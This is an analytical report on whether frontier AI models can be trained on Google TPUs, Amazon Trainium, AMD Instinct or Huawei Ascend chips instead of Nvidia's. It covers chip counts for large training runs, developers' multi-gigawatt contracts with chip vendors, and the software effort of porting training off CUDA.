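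## Can a frontier model be trained without Nvidia chips?

Google trained Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models of late 2025, on its own TPUs rather than Nvidia chips. Other vendors' chips have a weaker record. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on Amazon's Trainium chips but does not disclose how much of the training runs on them. Huawei has reported a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP on its Ascend chips, and the best-documented runs on AMD's Instinct chips are much smaller.

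Companies often say that a model "uses" a certain chip, which can mean that the chip was used to pre-train, fine-tune or serve it. Pre-training starts from random values and uses trillions of tokens (word fragments). Fine-tuning is further training, and serving is running the finished model for users. A chip can be good at serving a finished model but lack the networking or software for pre-training. The best evidence that a vendor's chips can train a frontier model is therefore a complete run, from random values to finished model, on those chips alone.

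### Google's TPUs

Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on TPUs with its own software, JAX and Pathways, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). The card also states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, which rules out Google having done most of the training on other hardware and only finished it on TPUs.

The card does not explicitly rule out a supporting role for other chips. But Cafetech in English's *Google challenges Nvidia* quotes Google as saying that the model "was fully trained on our custom TPUs", and reports Google's statement that it was also serving the model only on TPUs at the time. These are Google's own claims, but they are plausible because it had also trained earlier Gemini models on TPUs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the previous generation, describes training on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in more than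 one data centre.

Gemini 3 Pro was clearly a frontier model when Google released it in November 2025. In *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis calls it arguably the best in the world at that point. The firm argues that Google has since fallen far behind OpenAI and Anthropic. It does not attribute this to the chips, and says that Google's cloud business won an internal contest for computing power.

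Google's later models are not all separate evidence that a frontier model can be trained without Nvidia chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, is based on Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, so it does not count as a second training run from scratch. However, Google probably still relies on TPUs for its largest runs, since it says in *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* that it trains its models on the newest TPU generations.

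### Amazon's Trainium and Project Rainier

Trainium's main test is Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. Amazon said in *AWS Trainium2 Instances Now Generally Available* (2024) that Rainier would spread model training across hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips and provide more than five times the computing power that Anthropic had used to train its models of the time.

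By October 2025, Amazon was operating nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, which Anthropic was using to build and deploy Claude. Amazon expected Claude to be running on more than a million of them by the end of the year, for both training and inference. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was using over a million "to train and serve Claude", as quoted in Wccftech's *Amazon Doubles Down On Anthropic With $5 Billion Fresh Injection*.

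Some of this work is certainly training. Amazon says its chip designers use feedback from Claude training workloads to shape future versions of Trainium. But "train and serve" could mean anything from complete pre-training runs to a little fine-tuning on chips used mostly to answer users' questions.

Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, gives the most specific account of how Anthropic divides Rainier's chips between inference and training. He reports that most of the chips handle inference, and that Anthropic uses a portion of them for training runs in the evening and pauses those runs during the day, when more people are using Claude. The account dates from October 2025, and Anthropic may have changed the arrangement since.

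Anthropic also trains on non-Nvidia chips. Its *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* lists Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs as the company's three chip platforms. The company has since added AMD's GPUs. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market prospectus describes software that assigns work to different chips across its cloud providers. Anthropic says this software took years of investment to build.

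The prospectus does not give each chip's share of the work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from it that at least 66% of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. If Rainier was still mainly serving users then, as in Albergotti's account, Anthropic must have done much of its training on other chips, probably TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

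Anthropic is confirmed to have used Trainium in training its models, but there is no comparable public confirmation that any Claude model was trained entirely on it. Even if none was, a limit on Nvidia's chips would give Anthropic a strong reason to do all of its training on Trainium if it can already do part of it there.

### AMD's Instinct

Researchers have trained complete language models on AMD chips, but only small ones by frontier standards. In the best comparison with Nvidia, Groeneveld and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter model in *OLMo* twice, once on AMD's MI250X chips in LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, and once on Nvidia's A100s. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.) After 2 trillion tokens, the two versions performed almost identically.

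A common rule of thumb puts the size of a pre-training run at

*FLOP* ≈ 6 × *parameters* × *tokens*.

By this rule, each OLMo run took about 8 × 10²² FLOP. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (Luukkonen et al., 2024) describes a larger run on LUMI, with 34 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 2,500 times as large as the Poro run.

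Engineers have also tested AMD chips on larger models without completing the training. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash et al., 2023) reports running a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 MI250X chips at about 32% of their rated speed. The test showed that the chips could share the work of training a very large model, but it was too short to show that a cluster could keep running for months despite hardware failures and software faults.

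Frontier developers' recent work with AMD is mostly too new, or too vaguely described, to show whether a frontier model can be trained on AMD's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* reports that Anthropic got one of its models working on AMD's MI355X in about three days, but the work covered only prompt processing, which is part of running a finished model. OpenAI has received some of AMD's newer Helios racks, and one of its engineers said checking them took a few days. Neither account describes a frontier training run. Anthropic's first capacity on the MI450, the chip in those racks, is not due until 2027.

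### Huawei's Ascend

Huawei's own researchers have published the largest well-documented runs on Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra* (Yin et al., 2025) describes a model with 135 billion parameters, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. The rule of thumb gives about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold for extra duties in the EU's AI Act. This was a full pre-training run, about 50 times as large as Poro's but only about a fiftieth of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run.

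A companion report, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), describes a model with 718 billion parameters, only a fraction of which are active for any one token. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reported using 30% of their rated speed, which is respectable for such a model. But Huawei wrote both reports about its own products, and it had its own engineers available to fix problems.

Developers outside Huawei may find Ascend chips harder to use. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips and run into persistent technical problems. DeepSeek then trained the model on Nvidia chips and kept Ascend for inference. A Chinese model described as "running on Ascend" may therefore have been trained on Nvidia chips.

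### How many chips a frontier run needs

The number of chips needed for a run is

*chips* = *total FLOP* ÷ (*FLOP per second per chip* × *utilisation* × *seconds*).

Utilisation is the fraction of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, probably about the size of the largest runs of 2025, with 40% utilisation and 100 days to finish. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so with chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the answer is

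5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 chips.

Current chips are faster than this, at least in 8-bit arithmetic. Google rates its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, at 4.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and AMD rates the MI355X at 5.0 × 10¹⁵. Epoch AI puts Trainium2 at about 66% of an H100, or 1.3 × 10¹⁵. This matches the figure from an Amazon engineer, who told Albergotti that Rainier could deliver 1,300 exaflops, which is 1.3 × 10¹⁵ for each of a million chips.

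The next table shows the formula's results for each chip. The fleet share is the computing power needed for the smaller run as a percentage of all the AI computing power the vendor had supplied by the end of 2025.

| Chip | Chips for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Share of vendor's fleet | Chips for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | 31,000 | 2% | 310,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 111,000 | 7% | 1.1 million |
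| AMD MI355X | 29,000 | 6% | 290,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 73,000 | 0.5% | 730,000 |

These figures are optimistic, because many developers still do some or all of their training in 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at about half the speed on all four chips. Utilisation could also be lower on chips that a developer knows less well. A run that used 16-bit arithmetic throughout and reached only 20% utilisation would need four times as many chips. That is about 8% of Google's TPU fleet and roughly a quarter of Amazon's or AMD's, so any of the three fleets could still complete the run in theory.

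Huawei's chip supply is more limited. Its Ascend 910C has a rated speed of about 0.78 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the same run would take about 185,000 chips at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI cites estimates of 2025 production that range from about 300,000 chips (Bloomberg) to 653,000 (SemiAnalysis). Huawei made about 50,000 more in 2024, so the run would take between a quarter and just over half of all the 910Cs it had made by the end of 2025. At the 30% utilisation Huawei reported for its own large model, that share would be between about a third and 70%.

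A training run would need fewer of the newer chips. Google Cloud has announced an eighth generation of TPUs, and Amazon has been installing Trainium3 since late 2025. Public estimates of how many Trainium3 chips are in use are hard to find, so Trainium2 is still the better basis for comparing the number of chips a run needs with the number in use.

### Why a large fleet is not enough

A hundred thousand chips scattered among a thousand customers cannot easily train one model, because the chips have to exchange results at every step of pre-training. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of parameter updates takes up about 2 terabytes in 16-bit form. If the network is slow, the chips sit idle until the data arrives.

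Chip makers deal with this by building networks in layers. Amazon uses its fastest links to join 64 Trainium2 chips into an UltraServer, then connects the UltraServers through a second network that runs within and between data centres. The 111,000 chips in the table would fill about 1,700 UltraServers. Google connects far more chips at the first level. A group of Ironwood chips, called a pod, can have nearly 10,000 according to Techzine's *Google launches long awaited Ironwood TPU for AI inferencing*, and Google gives the exact maximum as 9,216. The same training run would therefore need three or four pods.

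The chips also have to be close together, or have very good connections between sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in more than one data centre, but it owns the data centres and much of the network between them. A developer renting spare chips from a dozen small cloud companies would find this much harder. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks, depends less on good connections. Much of it consists of generating answers, which separate groups of chips can do without exchanging results at every step.

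Finally, competing demands for computing power would not stop Google from doing the example run. Epoch AI notes that about half of Google's AI computing power goes to its cloud business, and its other services need some of the rest. But the run would need only about 5% of the computing power Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025, or 9% in 16-bit arithmetic.

The daily pauses at Rainier could matter more. If Anthropic trained on a third of the chips at Rainier's Indiana campus for eight hours a day, it would use only a ninth of the campus's capacity. The run would take about 140 days, compared with 16 if the whole campus worked around the clock. But Anthropic could use more of the chips for training if a model mattered enough to the company.

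### The largest clusters outside Nvidia

The Indiana campus, in New Carlisle, is probably the largest cluster of non-Nvidia AI chips with a public size estimate. Using satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI estimates that it had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips in late December 2025, with a 90% interval of 500,000 to 1 million. A second Rainier site, in Madison, Mississippi, had about 320,000. In *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, SemiAnalysis expected the largest campus to reach just under a million chips and found that Trainium2 lagged behind Nvidia's systems in many ways. That would lower utilisation, but probably not by enough to rule out a run of this size.

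Albergotti reports, citing an unnamed source, that Rainier also has chips in Pennsylvania. Amazon often describes the whole project as one cluster, but the New Carlisle campus alone is a safer basis for estimating what Anthropic could train in a single run. The example run would use about 16% of the campus's estimated chips, or 30% if it used 16-bit arithmetic.

Google probably has very large clusters, but it does not publish their sizes. The largest TPU job with a published chip count may still be a demonstration from November 2023, in which Google connected 50,944 TPU v5e chips. The v5e is a small, cheap chip, so together they had only about as much computing power as 10,000 H100s, or about half that of a single full Ironwood pod. If Google's recent models took anywhere near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, Google must have used much more computing power than it did in that demonstration.

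The largest well-documented AMD system is El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It has 44,544 MI300A chips, which combine a GPU with an ordinary processor. At 40% utilisation, El Capitan would need about 166 days to complete the example run in 8-bit arithmetic, and nearly a year in 16-bit. But the laboratory built it mainly for nuclear weapons research and is unlikely to lend it to an AI company for that long. Commercial AMD clusters may now be larger, as cloud companies have been ordering AMD chips in large numbers, but there are few reliable counts of how many are running.

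### Runs ten times larger

A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be much harder to fit on some of these fleets. On Google's TPUs, it would take about 34 full Ironwood pods, or a fifth of the TPU computing power in existence at the end of 2025. That is nearly half of the computing power Google DeepMind was using at the time. Google could have done the run only by delaying a lot of other work.

The run would have pushed Amazon's fleet close to its limit, using two-thirds of all the computing power in Amazon's own chips. The whole New Carlisle campus would have taken about five months to complete it, or ten months in 16-bit arithmetic. AMD's chips had enough computing power in total, but the run would have needed about 60% of it, and many companies own those chips. Huawei had not made enough 910Cs to complete such a run in 100 days, even if it could have used all of them.

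But developers will have more chips by the time they attempt runs this large. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and at that rate it would grow five- or sixfold over the same period. If every vendor's fleet grew at that pace, a frontier run would need about twice as large a share of each fleet. It would take about 4% of Google's fleet instead of 2%, and about 12% of Amazon's or AMD's instead of 6% or 7%.

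Developers can also use fewer chips and train for longer. The formula multiplies the number of chips by time, so half as many chips can complete the same run in 200 days. Most companies would dislike the delay, because competitors would release new models in the meantime and better chips would arrive before the run ended. But a developer facing a strict cap on Nvidia's chips might well accept a slower run on other hardware.

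It is hard to tell how close the frontier already is to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI has only limited data on how closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, were trained after early 2025. The Gemini 3 Pro model card gives neither the number of chips nor the total operations, and Anthropic's prospectus treats the company's computing power as one shared pool. Outsiders can estimate whether a fleet of chips is big enough for a given run, but without such figures for 2026 models, they usually cannot tell how large a run its owner has completed.

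## Which AI developers have contracted for other vendors' chips?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each agreed to buy or rent several gigawatts of capacity that uses chips from vendors other than Nvidia. About two-thirds of the value of Anthropic's known contracts, the largest share of the three, is for TPUs, Trainium and AMD's Instinct. Google already relies mostly on its own TPUs, while Microsoft and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) still depend mainly on Nvidia. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have also signed large new contracts for Nvidia chips, so their deals with other vendors will probably reduce Nvidia's share of frontier computing power without reducing its sales.

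### The main contracts

The table includes three deals for Nvidia chips to show what developers bought from Nvidia while signing with its rivals. A dash marks details that are hard to find in public sources.

| Date | Parties | Chips | Size | Schedule | Delivered by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Anthropic, Amazon | Trainium | — | Multi-year | Over 1 million Trainium2 in use |
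| Oct 2025 | OpenAI, AMD | Instinct MI450 series | 6 GW | From late 2026 | First racks running |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI, Broadcom | OpenAI's own design (Jalapeño) | 10 GW | Late 2026 to 2029 | Small deployments planned for around year-end |
| Oct 2025 | Anthropic, Google | TPU | Up to 1 million chips, over 1 GW | 2026 | Some capacity running |
| Nov 2025 | OpenAI, Amazon | Nvidia GPUs | $38 billion | Seven years | — |
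| Nov 2025 | Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia | Nvidia GPUs | $30 billion, later at least $44.9 billion | Nov 2026 to May 2033 | Term just starting |
| Jan 2026 | OpenAI, Cerebras | Cerebras | 750 MW | In stages to 2028 | — |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI, Amazon | Trainium | About 2 GW | — | — |
| Feb 2026 | Meta, AMD | Instinct, including a custom version | Up to 6 GW | From late 2026 | First racks under test |
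| Feb 2026 | Meta, Google | TPU rental (press reports) | — | — | — |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Broadcom | TPU | About 3.5 GW | 2027 to 2031 | Not yet due |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic, Amazon | Trainium | Up to 5 GW, over $100 billion | Ten years | Target of 1 GW during 2026 |
| May–Oct 2026 | Anthropic, SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Full capacity due Dec 2026 |
| Jul 2026 | Anthropic, AMD | Instinct MI450 | 2 GW | First gigawatt in early 2027 | First racks running |
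| Oct 2026 | OpenAI, Google | TPU (press reports) | Terms unknown | — | — |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI, TensorWave | Instinct MI455X | 457 MW for six years | Early 2027 to early 2028 | Not yet due |

Very little of the AMD capacity exists yet. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD started volume shipments of the MI455X in the third quarter of 2026, and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were running their first Helios racks by early November. AMD has agreed to supply OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic with up to 14 GW in total, but expects customers to install only about 3 GW of its chips in 2027. Most of the contracted capacity would therefore arrive in 2028 or later.

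Several of Anthropic's contracts have grown since it announced them. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the original Microsoft commitment as $30 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus lists at least $44.9 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. The SpaceXAI deal was originally worth up to $45 billion, according to inter.capital's table of commitments, and is now worth up to $120.5 billion. The April 2026 TPU agreement had no public price, but Anthropic has since disclosed about $161 billion in rent for TPU systems leased through Broadcom and at least $114.5 billion in purchases from Google.

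OpenAI's AMD capacity has had a less certain start. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that TensorWave, a neocloud that runs only AMD hardware, is the first such company OpenAI and AMD have named as a provider under their partnership. Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) puts TensorWave's installed capacity at 35 MW, so the company has to grow about thirteenfold in little more than a year to reach 457 MW. According to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*, TensorWave also lost a possible site in Texas when the developer Fermi ended a preliminary agreement to lease it up to 650 MW. The two companies had missed a deadline, even though AMD had planned to support TensorWave's credit.

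### How to read a chip deal

A gigawatt measures a data centre's electrical power, and the computing power it provides depends on the chips. OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 supported about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, so

1.74 million ÷ 1.9 ≈ 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt.

Newer chips do more work for each watt, so a gigawatt installed in 2027 should provide considerably more.

A deal for "up to 6 GW" may let the buyer scale back. A letter of intent is a weaker commitment, since the companies are only stating what they hope to agree on. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems came online. Five months later, Nvidia instead invested $30 billion in an ordinary funding round.

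Anthropic's prospectus describes firmer commitments. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and can leave only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Its AMD contract is also hard to leave but has no fixed dollar commitment. Anthropic can leave its largest Nvidia contract, with SpaceXAI, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that about $214 billion of Anthropic's infrastructure commitments, or 24%, have conditions or termination rights.

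Suppliers also offer buyers incentives. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs more AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. At an illustrative price of $200 a share, the full warrant would be worth $32 billion, or more than $5 billion for each of the 6 GW. AMD gave Meta a similar warrant. OpenAI and Meta may therefore have agreed to buy chips they would have rejected at the list price.

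Other suppliers lend to or invest in their customers. AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to James (2026) in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic in April 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more, tied to commercial milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Broadcom will provide up to $42 billion to help Anthropic pay its lease on TPU systems. Anthropic warns in its filing of potential conflicts of interest, according to Dina (2026) in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*.

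This financing can affect which chips a developer chooses. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that Google and AMD tie part of their funding to Anthropic's leases or its use of their equipment, and that Anthropic thinks money from its stock-market listing could give it more freedom to choose. The same article describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and investment firms will fund a new company to buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom could owe about $43 billion. Broadcom gave this guarantee partly because TPUs suit fewer customers than Nvidia's GPUs, which makes them harder to lease to someone else.

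Nvidia also finances its customers. It agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic as part of the Microsoft deal. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* cites estimates that young AI companies backed by Nvidia could provide about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue next year. Supplier financing is common among both Nvidia and its rivals, so it is a poor way to tell which deals reflect real demand.

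Some of the contracted capacity is for serving users. OpenAI describes Jalapeño, the chip it designed with Broadcom, as an inference chip, so the 10 GW Broadcom deal may add little to what OpenAI can train without Nvidia. Moving users' requests to Jalapeño could still help indirectly by freeing other chips for training. OpenAI also uses Cerebras's chips for fast responses. Trainium, TPUs and Instinct can all handle both training and inference, but the contracts do not usually specify how much of each the developer will do.

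### How much would remain on Nvidia

**Google** needs Nvidia least, since it trains its main models on its own TPUs. It still buys Nvidia chips, partly because its cloud customers want them. Epoch AI cites a report that Google had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, worth about $15 billion, by August 2024. It also cites an analyst's claim that a TPU shortage has forced Google to buy many Nvidia GPUs. Selling more TPUs to Anthropic, Meta and perhaps OpenAI could prolong that shortage.

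**Anthropic's** prospectus is the best basis for an estimate because it lists contracts by supplier. The next table groups the $782–807 billion of contracts that Tom's Hardware found in it.

| Chips | Contract value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TPU | $401–426 billion | 51–53% |
| Nvidia | $251 billion | 31–32% |
| Amazon, including Trainium | At least $110 billion | 14% |
| AMD | About $20 billion | 2–3% |

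Nvidia's share of the computing power is probably smaller than its share of the money, because its chips cost more for the same rated speed. But Anthropic doesn't break down its Amazon contract by chip, so some of that money may pay for Nvidia chips.

Anthropic's dependence on Nvidia will be higher in the next year or two than these totals suggest. Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once it receives the full capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five contracts with the largest stated amounts will average about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. The SpaceXAI and Microsoft contracts, both for Nvidia chips, account for about 43% of that. If Anthropic left the SpaceXAI contract early, Nvidia's share of the remaining contract value would fall to about a fifth.

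Broadcom expects to sell Anthropic far more gigawatts of chips than the two companies have announced. The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner* reports that Anthropic accounts for about half of the 32 GW that Broadcom expects to sell by early 2028. *Broadcom Aktie*, a German article for investors, lists 1 GW for 2026, 5 GW for 2027 and 10 GW for 2028, but labels the later figures as plans. Both sources put the total at about 16 GW, more than three times the TPU capacity that Anthropic announced in October 2025 and April 2026.

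**OpenAI** used Nvidia chips almost exclusively at the end of 2025, so its contracts would bring the biggest change. According to Fakti.bg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced in August 2026 that OpenAI had committed to building 12 GW of infrastructure by 2030. He presumably meant capacity with Nvidia chips. If so, and if OpenAI also takes all the AMD, Broadcom, Trainium and Cerebras capacity in the table, its contracts total about 31 GW, of which Nvidia supplies 39%. Excluding Broadcom and Cerebras, whose chips are mainly for inference, raises Nvidia's share to 60%.

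Those percentages are rough, and some of the capacity may never arrive. The Broadcom total is particularly uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* reports that OpenAI planned a broader rollout of Jalapeño only in 2027. CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relays an unconfirmed report from 1 December 2026 that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 MW of the chips at one site, or 3% of the 10 GW Broadcom total. Google's TPUs could reduce Nvidia's share further. The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* cites an unnamed person who said OpenAI intended to buy them, but the size of any order is unknown.

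**Meta** still relied mainly on Nvidia at the end of 2025. AMD says Meta already uses Instinct chips for training and for ranking and recommending content, but AMD's example of large-scale training involves recommendation models. Meta is still testing its first Helios racks.

In February 2026, the month it signed with AMD, Meta also announced a multi-year agreement for millions of Nvidia GPUs. The two deals are hard to compare because the Nvidia deal is measured in GPUs and the AMD deal in gigawatts. At roughly 2 kilowatts per GPU, two million Nvidia chips would need about 4 GW, compared with up to 6 GW for the AMD deal. If the Nvidia chips Meta already has are included, Nvidia might end up supplying about half of Meta's computing power, or more if Meta buys less from AMD than planned. TPUs rented from Google would lower that share by an unknown amount.

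**SpaceXAI** uses Nvidia chips for nearly all its computing power, and large contracts between it and other vendors are hard to find. Its main recent change was a 2026 agreement to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. The agreement transferred the use of a large number of Nvidia chips from one frontier developer to another.

**Microsoft** also relies mainly on Nvidia. It designs some of its own chips, and Epoch AI attributes most of AMD's 2024 Instinct sales to Microsoft and Meta, but Microsoft has not announced an AMD order comparable to Meta's or OpenAI's. Its contract to provide Anthropic with Nvidia capacity until 2033 gives it a reason to keep Nvidia systems.

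### Why developers use several vendors

Scarcity is probably the most important reason developers contract for other vendors' chips, since a developer short of computing power may take any chip that works. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity. The Straits Times describes OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs as part of an effort to add capacity quickly. Epoch AI reports that hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause.

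Developers cite cost nearly as often. Google said Anthropic chose TPUs partly for how much work they do for the price. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, Anthropic says the software that spreads its work across four kinds of chip reduces both its costs and its dependence on any one supplier. Anthropic also says using several platforms lets it match each job to the most suitable chip and makes its service more resilient. OpenAI says early tests of Jalapeño show much better performance per watt than current leading chips, though it was judging its own product.

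Companies rarely say in public that they want bargaining power, since they still have to negotiate with their suppliers. Anthropic's wish to depend less on a single vendor comes close to such a statement. A developer that can run its models on both Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs can bargain with either company for a lower price or earlier delivery. This gives developers a reason to keep some capacity with each vendor even when one vendor's chips are better.

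None of these explanations mentions governance features. Nvidia also announced its compulsory monitoring of foreign neoclouds on 30 November 2026, after all the deals in the table. The contracts therefore show how willing developers are to use other chips for commercial reasons, but are not evidence that developers are trying to avoid monitoring.

### Replacing Nvidia or adding to it

The deals could mean that developers are already replacing Nvidia. OpenAI relied almost entirely on Nvidia, then signed agreements with AMD, Broadcom, Amazon and Cerebras within about five months. Anthropic has committed more money to TPUs than to all its Nvidia capacity, and much of the TPU spending is hard to cancel. The Daily Upside cites a forecast from the research firm Omdia that custom chips such as TPUs will outsell GPUs as soon as 2028, although counting chips understates Nvidia's share of computing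 power.

Developers do not appear to be replacing Nvidia, since its sales are still growing. Its quarterly revenue rose from $96 billion to about $108 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fakti.bg. Anthropic signed its SpaceXAI contracts in the same months that it was expanding its TPU and AMD orders, and Google and Amazon remained major Nvidia customers in 2025. Developers seem to be adding vendors because they cannot get enough computing power from any one of them.

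That could change if supply catches up with demand. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in November 2026 that several chip makers were counting on orders from the same few customers, whose combined purchases might not justify all the planned factories. Developers would then have to decide which contracts to cut. Anthropic could drop SpaceXAI's Nvidia chips fairly easily, but would have to keep paying for most of its TPUs and Trainium chips.

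The evidence so far suggests that developers are adding other vendors' chips to their Nvidia chips, not replacing them. A developer that keeps its Nvidia chips can still escape a limit on them if it has enough other chips for its largest training run. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 730,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days at 40% utilisation. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of computing capacity to power, that is about 0.8 GW, or 1.6 GW with 16-bit arithmetic. Anthropic's first gigawatt from AMD, due in the first half of 2027, could be enough on its own, and Broadcom plans to supply Anthropic with about five times as much TPU capacity that year.

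## How hard is it to move training off Nvidia?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have ordered chips from Nvidia's rivals, but they can train on those chips only if their software runs well on them. For a frontier developer, adapting the software costs little compared with the chips, but it takes time and specialist engineers. For a university group or a company with a few hundred GPUs, adapting the software can cost more than switching chips saves.

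### What carries over to other chips

Most of the difficulty comes from CUDA, the software platform that Nvidia released in 2007. It includes a programming language for Nvidia's GPUs, debugging tools and libraries of ready-made code. Researchers usually write models in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX rather than in CUDA, and lower layers of software translate that code into instructions for the chip. A developer that changes chips can keep most of its model code but has to replace much of the software beneath it.

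| Layer | AMD Instinct | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch or JAX with few changes | JAX with few changes, PyTorch with more | PyTorch or JAX with some changes |
| Compiler | AMD versions of common compilers | XLA | Neuron |
| Hand-written kernels | Translate, then retune | Rewrite in Pallas | Rewrite in NKI |
| Communication between chips | RCCL, a near-copy of Nvidia's NCCL | Mostly handled by XLA | Amazon's own library |
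| Debugging tools | Replace | Replace | Replace |
| Engineers' experience | Carries over in part | Mostly new | Mostly new |

AMD's platform, ROCm, imitates Nvidia's CUDA. Its programming language, HIP, has nearly the same commands, and AMD supplies tools that translate CUDA code into it. PyTorch even keeps the name "cuda" for an AMD GPU, so a script written for Nvidia chips often starts without edits. This makes ROCm the easiest alternative to start with, but AMD has to keep up with Nvidia's changes. *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) found that many of AMD's libraries were modified copies of Nvidia's, which caused compatibility problems.

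Google puts a compiler called XLA between the program and the chip. JAX passes the whole program to XLA, which merges operations, plans memory use and adds the communication between chips. XLA can target both GPUs and TPUs, so a developer that already uses JAX has much less to rewrite. PyTorch users can reach TPUs through PyTorch/XLA, which collects a model's operations into a graph for XLA to compile. This works best when every training step looks the same, because a change in the size of the data can force a slow recompilation.

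Amazon's Neuron tools also rely on a compiler, which turns PyTorch and JAX models into instructions for Trainium. Engineers who need more control can program the chip directly in NKI, Amazon's kernel language.

Kernels are the small programs that run on the chip and carry out steps such as matrix multiplication. Vendors provide kernels for common steps, but developers write their own for new model designs, or to merge several steps so that the chip doesn't keep moving intermediate results in and out of memory. A CUDA kernel runs only on Nvidia's chips, and moving one to a TPU usually means redesigning it because the two chips work differently. A GPU runs thousands of small threads at once. *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the TPU as working through its instructions in sequence and feeding very wide blocks of data to a large matrix unit.

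Only some kernels need this effort. Tschand and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, compared the output of the XLA compiler with expert hand-written kernels on the TPU v6e. For a large matrix multiplication from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, XLA reached about 79% of the matrix unit's rated speed, and hand-written code was no faster for this kind of work. For a common version of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, the expert kernel was 3.5 times as fast as XLA's. A developer moving to TPUs can therefore leave most of the arithmetic to the compiler and concentrate on attention and a few other steps.

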